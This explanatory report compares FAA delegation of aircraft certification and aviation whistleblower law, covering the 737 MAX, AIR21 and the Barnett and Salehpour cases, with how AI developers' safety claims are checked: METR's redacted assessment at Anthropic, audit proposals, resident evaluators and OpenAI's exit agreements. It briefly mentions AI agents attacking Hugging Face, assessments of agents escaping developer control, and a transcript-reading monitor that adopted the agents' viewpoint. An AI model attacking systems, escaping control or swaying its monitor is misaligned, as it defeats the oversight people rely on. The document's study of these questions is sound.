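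Under the changed-product rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can apply to amend the old certificate, and the FAA then looks mainly at the changes and the parts they affect. This makes sense for small changes, since re-examining everything else would waste engineers' time. But the MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The panel warned that reviewing only the changes could miss how a seemingly small one affected the whole aircraft, including its crew. Partly because of the cost, the FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts, which had been common on new aircraft types since 1982. It might have helped the crews in the two crashes, who faced many confusing warnings at once.

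These causes made each other worse. The rule gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as part of an old system, delegation allowed Boeing employees to approve that description, and the FAA had few people who could challenge it. The missing information probably mattered most, because a larger FAA, or one that certified the MAX as a new aircraft, would still have needed to know about the test result and the redesign.

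### What has changed since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main provisions on delegation address particular failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers of airliners must tell the FAA about any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew, and about any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, except for routine tasks.
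- The FAA must approve each new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit, and the company may not forbid members to talk to the agency.
- Managers at airliner manufacturers who interfere with the members' work face civil penalties.
- The FAA must revise the process for amended certificates so that it considers the whole aircraft.

The Act also ordered an expert study of safety at manufacturers with delegated authority, including Boeing (Fortune (2024)). If the disclosure rule had applied in 2012, Boeing would have had to report the "catastrophic" simulator result. The Act did not end the conflict of interest, because Boeing still pays the people who judge its designs.

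The Act gave manufacturers two years to finish certifying aircraft without a modern alerting system. Boeing could not meet that deadline for the 737-7 and 737-10, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for additional safety features across the MAX fleet. Boeing had argued that different alerting systems in closely related aircraft could confuse pilots. This concern is reasonable, but the same argument could justify keeping an old cockpit in service indefinitely. The FAA certified the 737-10 in October 2026 (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

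The FAA has also taken back one delegated task, the final check on each aircraft before delivery, and since returned it. The agency took full control of these checks for the MAX in 2019, and in 2022 it ended Boeing's right to check its own 787s because of production problems. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA tested whether it could return the work by having Boeing and government inspectors do the checks in alternate weeks from September 2025. The FAA found that both were reaching similar results, and in July 2026 it returned the checks on both models to Boeing. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said its inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

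Comparing the two sets of results was a sensible test, and regulators in other industries could copy it. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the two teams were checking different aircraft. Inspectors at this stage also check whether an aircraft matches its approved design. That might have exposed the inoperative sensor alert, which the design required to work, but not the flaws in MCAS, which was part of the approved design. The decision in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Boeing's staff can now judge a new design independently.

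### What a company should not decide alone

A regulator can let a company test its own product and even judge most of the results. On the MAX, Boeing also decided which results the FAA would see, whether a feature counted as new, and whether a late change required another safety review. A regulator that delegates needs to make those decisions itself. The company's reviewers also need to be able to take their doubts directly to the regulator, without a manager's permission.

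The same would apply to an AI developer that certified its own models. Suppose its staff approved an AI agent on the assumption that a human supervisor could stop it within a minute, and a later test showed that supervisors took ten minutes. The developer should have to report that result even if its reviewers thought it unimportant. If the developer then gave the agent access to more systems, the original approval should lapse until the regulator had looked at the change.

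## Who checks AI developers' safety claims, and how independently?

AI developers already do most of what Boeing's representatives did for the FAA, although no regulator has delegated certification to them. They decide which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release, test for those capabilities and judge the results. Outsiders usually see the evidence only if the developer chooses to share it.

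### How a developer clears a model for release

A developer first writes a safety framework, which names the dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic both set this threshold and decides whether it has been met. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, rather than, say, a growing supply of computing power.

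The developer's staff test each new model, its executives decide whether to release it, and the company publishes its own account of the results. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer can still release a model after reporting that no third-party evaluators were involved.

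Some developers invite an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or examines safety practices. In June 2026 METR, the non-profit that later investigated OpenAI's agents, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such evaluations cover models that a company is about to sell, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran a research model that OpenAI had not released.

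Governments also test some models. The UK's AI Security Institute examines the most capable ones before release, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

| Step | Who chooses the test? | Who pays? | Who sees the raw data? | Who can say no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Internal tests | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
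| Published report | The developer, within disclosure laws | The developer | Readers see only what it publishes | The developer |
| Independent evaluator | The evaluator and developer negotiate | It varies; METR took no fee for its 2026 work at Anthropic | The evaluator, as far as the developer allows | The developer |
| UK institute | The institute | British taxpayers | The institute, as far as the developer cooperates | The developer |

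In the US, the Trump administration can in practice hold up a release, though no statute sets the standard it should apply. Developers also hold back models themselves. The British minister was answering a question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. A developer may well make such decisions responsibly, but outsiders have little way of telling whether they are right.

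### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that outside auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

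Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions. Aviation regulators similarly certify both airlines and aircraft. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's released models in June 2026 would have learned nothing about how its on-call staff responded to warnings about its agents.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.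 At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

Current audits assume a fairly honest company. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models, and then acknowledged that its own practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

The rules on independence deal with several ways in which a company could influence its auditor:

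- Auditors disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- People wait for a period before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the other way.
- Auditors choose their own measures and criteria. The company can correct factual errors, but it has no say in the conclusions.

The hardest problem is who pays the evaluators. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits but do not settle on one.

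Their model for a body to supervise the auditors comes from accounting rather than aviation. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from selling it consultancy as from checking its accounts. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can discipline them. An AI version could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

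The proposal also requires auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and requires the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, and these organisations could gain work from an audit requirement. That is a reason to read the case for auditing with some care, though the independence rules would also apply to the authors' employers.

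### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the subject of the threshold in the company's framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people conducted some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI between 12 August and 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the data also included forecasts for a future model.

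In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. It was very unsure about both figures, and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

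The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR added models from other developers, it got 1.4. From these numbers alone, a reader could conclude that progress had sped up, but not by how much.

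METR had more evidence to work with, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions and listed the subjects involved, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and possible bottlenecks, but it could not show readers the evidence itself.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the redacted material could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a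 confidential copy by 11 December.

The subject probably made the redactions worse. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. METR said that, apart from cases it had noted, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions. A company can discuss its agents' misbehaviour without teaching its rivals much, but data on how fast its research is going, and why, would be valuable to all of them.

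### The two versions of Anthropic's August report

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic wrote that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

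The public sentence was defensible, since the central estimate was below two. But it left out how close the company was to its own threshold and how unsure it was whether it had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

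METR had been harsher about the previous report, Anthropic's February analysis of the same risk. In May, METR (2026) found that the analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected in particular that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. These criticisms are good evidence that METR uses its independence. Anthropic then invited METR back, which suggests that the company did not want a compliant evaluator.

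Even so, Anthropic kept a lot of control. METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and halfway through Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One METR team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

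METR had no power to stop or slow anything at Anthropic, but it could publish, and that may have had some effect. Cotra, who works for METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said in its securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

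### Annual audits and auditors for hire

Illinois has chosen to check AI developers through annual independent audits. When audits are mandatory, companies normally hire their own auditors, as listed companies do for their accounts. Rules like those in *Frontier AI Auditing* are therefore needed to stop auditors from competing to win business by being lenient. Annual audits make good use of scarce experts, because one team can visit several companies in turn.

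Two California bills from 2025 tried to establish who could check developers' safety claims. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to submit to outside checks, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. Neither bill became law that year. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits of the largest developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

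The main weakness of an annual audit is the gap between visits. If METR is right, Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. An auditor who came every January could miss a model that the company trained in March, used internally in May and replaced in the autumn.

### Evaluators inside the company

Having outside evaluators continuously present at a developer would close the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within predefined categories, though it decides what falls within them. This is narrower than its right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment.

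Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consultancy that announced a partnership in 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, so it may well meet Anthropic's criteria. But it still has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, and Brundage and colleagues' rules would require auditors to disclose that kind of relationship.

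Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The access is similar, but bank examiners work for public authorities that can give a bank orders, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish what it finds. The draft SAFE AI Act would come closer to bank supervision by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a law that puts evaluators inside frontier developers. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Those details matter more than where the evaluators work, because a company that can choose and dismiss them still has power over them.

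Nuclear power has used a stricter version of this design since the late 1970s. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, stations its own resident inspectors at power plants. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate, unfettered access as regular employees. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. An inspector can walk in to watch a night shift test a pump, and can take any concern to the NRC, which has the power to shut the plant down.

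Nuclear plant owners pay most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through fees, so industry money does not by itself ruin an inspector's independence. Inspectors can stay independent because a company cannot choose its inspector, set the fee or withhold it after a bad report. A levy on AI developers could fund evaluators in the same way.

Inspectors who work beside the same people for years can still come to see things as the company does. For this reason, the NRC limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant. Bank supervision has had the same problem. In 2014 journalists published recordings made by Carmen Segarra, a former examiner for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her account.

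Expertise is easier to build in nuclear power, because inspectors have time to learn a reactor that changes little over decades. AI evaluators have to keep up with models that change within months, and the people best able to do that can earn far more at a developer. But keeping a team the size of METR's at each of roughly five frontier developers all year would take only about a dozen people. A full audit would need several times as many, which still seems manageable if they are paid well enough not to leave for the companies they evaluate.

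A sensible system would combine the two designs. Resident evaluators would notice when a company changes a model or ignores a warning. A separate team with no daily ties to the company's staff would visit periodically to judge its safety practices as a whole, and could also check whether the resident evaluators had become too close to the company.

### Trade secrets, security and immature tests

Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. If METR had published Anthropic's methods for speeding up research, other companies could have used them, and AI development might have accelerated further. Some information could also help criminals or foreign governments. And giving more people access to a company's systems gives spies more people to recruit or hack.

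These are reasons to withhold some evidence from the public, but not from everyone outside the company. Byrne made this point to Anthropic when he asked for a confidential copy. Boeing shows the FAA designs it would never show Airbus, and a federal official who leaks a company's trade secrets commits a crime. Mowshowitz thought the redactions were an acceptable compromise to get the report at all, but he wants Congress to see the full version and supports a call to subpoena Anthropic.

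Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material too sensitive to share. Such summaries would need careful checking, since the model that METR used to read transcripts at OpenAI tended to adopt the agents' point of view. A regulator, rather than the developer, could also decide what to redact, after hearing the developer's case for each passage.

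The other common objection, which has some merit, is that the science of testing AI is too young to support formal audits. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights. Testing the model alone can also mislead, because the software around an agent can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Anthropic's models increasingly score so close to the maximum on the company's own benchmarks that the tests can't measure further progress well.

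But developers rely on the same immature methods when they decide that a model is safe to release. If the tests are too weak for an auditor to draw firm conclusions, they are too weak for the company as well, and an auditor has less reason to play down the uncertainty. A law requiring models to pass a fixed set of tests would be premature, but it would be reasonable to require that an outsider see the results and say how much they prove.

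Much of an auditor's work also needs no new science. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it left out results it didn't like and whether its managers acted on warnings. METR needed access to the private version of Anthropic's August report to find that it expressed less certainty than the public version, but the comparison only required reading both.

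## How well does the law protect aviation whistleblowers?

Auditors and inspectors have to know where to look, and sometimes only an employee can tell them. Congress saw Boeing's 2016 survey on undue pressure because a whistleblower handed it over. Whistleblowers risk being dismissed, demoted or otherwise punished for raising a concern. Since 2000, a federal law known as AIR21 has given aviation workers a way to fight such retaliation.

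AIR21 is meant to protect employees who face retaliation for reporting that someone has broken safety rules. Confidential error reports, by contrast, encourage pilots to admit their own mistakes.

### How an AIR21 complaint works

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, handles aviation whistleblowers' complaints. The current statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about an actual or alleged violation of an FAA rule or another federal law on aviation safety. It also protects those who start, testify in or help with a proceeding about a violation. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*, workers may also refuse a task that they reasonably believe would break a safety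 rule. The statute does not protect anyone who deliberately breaks such a rule without being told to.

The statute does not mention the press, so an employee who talks only to a journalist takes a bigger risk. The employee's report also has to concern a violation. FAA requirements are so broad that most dangers probably breach one of them, but the breach is not always obvious at the time. If a Boeing engineer had told the FAA how slowly a test pilot reacted to MCAS, the engineer might have had to argue that the design itself broke a rule, because Boeing had no duty to share the result.

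A mechanic whose airline dismisses her a week after she reports a skipped inspection has 90 days to file a complaint with OSHA. OSHA informs the airline and the FAA, then has 60 days to investigate and reach a finding. The mechanic must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. An email in which her manager complains about the report might be enough, even if he also complains about her lateness.

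The airline can still win if it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a higher standard than in most civil cases, where a party only has to be slightly more convincing than its opponent. The airline might meet it by showing that it had dismissed every other mechanic who was late as often as she was.

If OSHA sides with the mechanic, it orders the airline to reinstate her with back pay and compensation, and can make it pay her legal costs. The airline must take her back even while it contests the order. Either side can ask for a hearing before one of the Labor Department's administrative law judges, then appeal to the department's review board and then to a federal court of appeals. If she complained in bad faith, she may have to pay up to $1,000 of the airline's legal fees.

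Under AIR21, aviation workers can appeal to a federal court of appeals, but they cannot take a slow case out of the Labor Department and start again in a federal trial court. Employees who report fraud at listed companies can do this, and did so in 89 cases between the 2018 and 2023 financial years. Schweller (2024), in *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*, complains that AIR21 gives workers no right to appeal to a federal court, which is not quite right because the court of appeals is one.

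Schweller also reports that a 2024 law lets the FAA fine companies that retaliate. The law firm NT Lakis says the maximum fine is $1.2 million. In AIR21's text, though, the fine is for disobeying a Labor Department order, so a company that retaliated, lost its case and then obeyed the order might pay only what it owed the employee.

### What the 2020 reform added

At first, AIR21 protected only employees of airlines and their contractors (U.S. Code, *Protection of employees providing air safety information*, 2001). An aircraft manufacturer's employee therefore had to argue that the manufacturer was an airline's contractor. In one case, a worker said his employer had fired him for reporting safety problems on an aircraft tested in Wichita, Kansas (Department of Labor, 2021). OSHA rejected his complaint, partly because the employer was not an airline.

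After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress closed this gap with the *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* (2020). AIR21 now expressly covers companies that hold FAA certificates to design or build aircraft, along with their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. An engineer at Boeing, or at a company that makes sensors for Boeing, has the same protection as an airline mechanic.

### John Barnett's seven years

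John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years and in November 2010 became a quality manager at its 787 plant in North Charleston, South Carolina. Barnett's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) gives his side of what followed. These are his allegations:

| Date | What Barnett said he reported | What he said happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Pressure to work outside approved procedures | A manager belittled him in front of his team and moved him to a later shift |
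| June 2014 | A manager who ignored violations | Boeing's ethics office upheld his complaint, but a month later his performance rating fell |
| August 2014 | Titanium slivers up to three inches long on wiring | A manager told him to let it go, and Boeing put someone else in charge |
| August 2016 | Failures in 75 of 300 emergency oxygen bottles | Boeing took him off the investigation |
| September 2016 | A manager who took a defective part from a scrap bin for use on an aircraft | Boeing upheld the complaint, then blocked his move to another job |
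| October 2016 | Retaliation by his managers | The plant's own staff investigated and rejected the complaint |

Barnett said he learned in January 2017 that he was on a list of 49 "Quality Managers to get rid of". He filed his AIR21 complaint three days later, on 16 January, and retired early on 1 March. AIR21's 90-day limit meant that Boeing's actions before mid-October 2016 were too old to support a complaint by themselves. That may be partly why he argued that his managers' actions formed a continuing hostile work environment.

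Some of his conclusions went further than his evidence. He claimed that a quarter of the oxygen bottles on 787s in service would fail, but he had found the problem among parts the plant had set aside as suspect, and those bottles were probably worse than the ones on aircraft. The FAA partly agreed with another of his complaints, finding in 2017 that the plant had lost track of dozens of defective parts.

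OSHA should have decided Barnett's retaliation case within 60 days, but this first stage alone seems to have taken around four years. The Labor Department's judges take a case only after OSHA has made its finding, and Barnett's case before them has a case number from 2021.

Barnett died in March 2024, seven years after he filed, while he was partway through giving evidence under oath. The authorities later ruled his death a suicide. His lawyers continued the AIR21 case for his estate (Fortune, 2025), and a year later his family sued Boeing for wrongful death. ABC News' *The family of an airplane safety whistleblower is suing Boeing* quotes the family's lawyers, who accused the company of a "campaign of harassment, abuse and intimidation".

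Boeing settled in 2025, agreeing to pay at least $50,000 over Barnett's death, including $20,000 for legal fees and costs (Claims Journal, 2025). A wider, confidential agreement also ended the retaliation case. Boeing denied that anything it did or failed to do had contributed to his death, and said it had reviewed and addressed the issues he raised years earlier.

The case therefore ended without a final ruling on whether Boeing had retaliated. The settlement does not prove retaliation, because companies also settle to avoid publicity and legal costs. But AIR21 clearly worked badly for Barnett. A favourable standard of proof helps little if a whistleblower has to wait seven years for a judge to apply it. After that long, few people would want their old job back.

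### Ed Pierson and Sam Salehpour

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle. In June 2018, four months before the Lion Air crash, he urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because tired staff and late parts were leading to mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. After the crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and the board, and in December 2019 he testified publicly to the House of Representatives. His view that factory mistakes contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes remains disputed.

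Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, took his concerns to the FAA in January 2024. The FAA had opened an investigation by March, and in April he spoke to the press and testified to the Senate. He said workers had used excessive force to close gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage, which could cause cracks. He warned that the fuselage could eventually break apart in flight (Rose, 2024, *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787*).

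ArcaMax's *Boeing says no 787 safety risk after whistleblower raises troubling claims* reports Salehpour's claim that in Boeing's own inspections of 26 aircraft, nearly 99% of the results exceeded the permitted gap of five thousandths of an inch. It also reports Boeing's reply that the first 787s had such gaps too, including one that went through 165,000 simulated flights, or three and a half lifetimes, without structural damage. Before the Senate hearing, Boeing officials also said that the company's method of pulling sections together kept gaps within the limit 99% of the time (Fortune, 2024). The Daily Herald reports that Hart-Smith, a former Boeing engineer whom managers had sidelined after he criticised the 787's design, defended the aircraft.

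Regulators already knew about some of the gaps. The FAA had halted 787 deliveries for nearly a year from 2021, partly because of them. The result of its investigation into Salehpour's claims is less clear. AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787* describes a June 2025 letter in which his lawyer, Debra Katz, wrote that the FAA had finished its report six months earlier but not published it. She had understood from an FAA investigator's comments that many of Salehpour's concerns "had been substantiated". Her account still seems to be the only public one of what the FAA found.

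In August 2026 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) ordered repeated ultrasonic inspections of certain 787s, 17 of them registered in the US, because oversized gaps and high pull-up forces may cause cracks where the wings join the body. Undetected cracks could eventually make the wing structure fail. Salehpour had described the same mechanism in a different joint, but the FAA acted on an investigation by Boeing and does not mention him. The directive supports his general point that forcing parts together can be dangerous, but it does not show that the fuselage joints he complained about are unsafe.

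The Foundation for Aviation Safety, which Pierson went on to lead, used the consultation on this directive to ask how the FAA was holding Boeing accountable for manufacturing defects. The FAA replied only that the question was not a request to change the directive.

Under AIR21, OSHA decides whether a company punished a whistleblower, not whether its aircraft are safe, so a complaint under that law could not have settled either man's safety claims. Salehpour went to the FAA, which can order inspections, and it opened an investigation within about two months. But unless the FAA publishes its findings, other Boeing employees cannot tell whether speaking up helped.

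### What the outcome figures show

OSHA publishes the outcomes of whistleblower complaints under each law it enforces. The table adds up the financial years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome | AIR21 complaints | Share | Share under all the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 13 | 3% | 1% |
| The parties settled | 81 | 17% | 24% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 330 | 68% | 57% |
| The employee withdrew it | 60 | 12% | 16% |
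| The employee took it to federal court | 0 | 0% | 2% |

OSHA opened 417 AIR21 cases in those years, fewer than the 484 outcomes in the table, partly because some of the outcomes came from older cases. New cases fell from 88 in 2018 to 64 in 2023. OSHA upheld a higher share in 2016, 8 out of 118, according to its *Data and Statistics for FY16 to FY21*.

OSHA's tables don't show how long cases take, and Barnett's may have been unusually slow. But the 60-day target looks unrealistic given the workload. JD Supra reports that OSHA had about 114 full-time staff for its whistleblower programme and opened 3,352 cases in 2025, or about 29 per staff member.

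About one in five AIR21 complaints ended with a settlement or a finding for the employee, while OSHA upheld 3%. The first figure is a better guide to a worker's chances because employers with a weak defence have good reason to settle, so many of the strongest complaints never reach a finding. OSHA dismissed some complaints because they were filed too late or concerned an employer the law did not cover. The safety warning behind a dismissed complaint may still have been right.

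OSHA's investigators can also be wrong. Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program* describes a 2010 audit in which the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of investigations failed to meet at least one of eight essential requirements. The audit is old and covered three laws other than AIR21, so it cannot show how many AIR21 complaints OSHA gets wrong today. But it is a reason not to assume that every complaint OSHA dismissed was unfounded.

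The low success rate doesn't prove that OSHA favours employers either. Filing a complaint is free and requires no special form, so people with weak cases have little reason not to file. The inspector general could learn more by having new investigators re-examine a random sample of dismissed AIR21 complaints. This review would still miss employees who were too frightened to complain and managers who didn't retaliate because they feared a complaint.

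### Should the FAA pay for tips?

AIR21 is meant only to put employees back where they were before the company punished them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also rewards whistleblowers, paying them between 10% and 30% of what it collects if their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million.

Whistleblower lawyer Mary Inman and SpaceX whistleblower Ashley Kosak want something similar for aviation. Inman and Kosak (2022), in *Air travel could be much safer with an aviation whistleblower program*, propose an office inside the FAA that would take anonymous tips online and pay substantial rewards. (Inman's law firm represents whistleblowers, so it could gain from such a programme.)

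Their main evidence comes from the car industry. Mark Lillie, an employee of the airbag maker Takata, warned the company about a dangerous propellant and resigned in 2001 when it ignored him. He had no government programme to go to, and eventually told his story to *The New York Times*, which published it in 2014. By 2022 the airbags had killed more than two dozen people. Congress created a reward programme for the car industry in 2015, and a Hyundai engineer, Gwang Ho Kim, used it to report engine defects. Regulators imposed $81 million in penalties and paid him $24 million, close to the maximum share the programme allows.

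One successful case does not show that rewards generally prevent accidents, and we cannot know whether a reward would have led anyone to stop Takata earlier. But back pay does not make up for the careers that people can lose by reporting their employers.

Reward programmes have some protection against weak or opportunistic claims, the usual objection to them, because a tip earns nothing unless the government collects a penalty. Such claims mainly burden the staff who have to read them. In the 2024 financial year, two people sent the SEC more than half of all the tips it received. The FAA would need enough engineers to screen tips quickly, or a serious warning could wait behind hundreds of poor ones. The agency could also refuse further tips from people who repeatedly send baseless ones.

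The size of the rewards would be harder to adapt. If the FAA fined a manufacturer $1.2 million for a safety violation, the same as the maximum fine for retaliation, a whistleblower's share would be between $120,000 and $360,000, which might not replace many years of an engineer's pay. A whistleblower who reported a hazard that broke no rule would get nothing. Fines also tend to be larger after a disaster, so early warnings would earn the least.

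The FAA could instead pay a fixed sum to any insider whose information led it to order an inspection or repair, whether or not it fined anyone. This would need public money, but it would reward people for preventing accidents. The FAA would have to exclude hazards that it or the company was already fixing, or employees could collect money for reporting routine engineering work.

Anonymity might protect some employees better than a reward, because a company cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify. Anonymity would have done little for Barnett, whose job was to report defects to his own managers. People in his position need a quick decision, and Congress could help by letting them take their cases to a federal trial court if OSHA misses its deadline by several months.

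## What protects AI employees who raise safety concerns?

Employees of AI developers have no equivalent of AIR21. A few state laws protect certain warnings about AI, and Congress is considering a federal law. Until 2024, OpenAI used a contract under which former employees could lose a lot of money for criticising the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from disparaging the company and also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing.

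OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox described the agreements in May 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat may still have kept employees quiet, because OpenAI had no reason to take equity from someone who stayed silent to keep it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reports that they wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without fear of retaliation. The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, made four requests of AI companies:

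- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to let staff discuss risks openly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. Their request for a route to an independent organisation attracted little attention at the time, but OpenAI and three of its researchers fell out over a similar issue in 2026.

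In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI to describe its non-retaliation policies and say who received employees' reports. CapEdge reported that by August, Altman had said OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and its power to cancel vested equity. This helped people who had already left, but it was a change of company policy that later management could reverse.

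### Dangers that break no law

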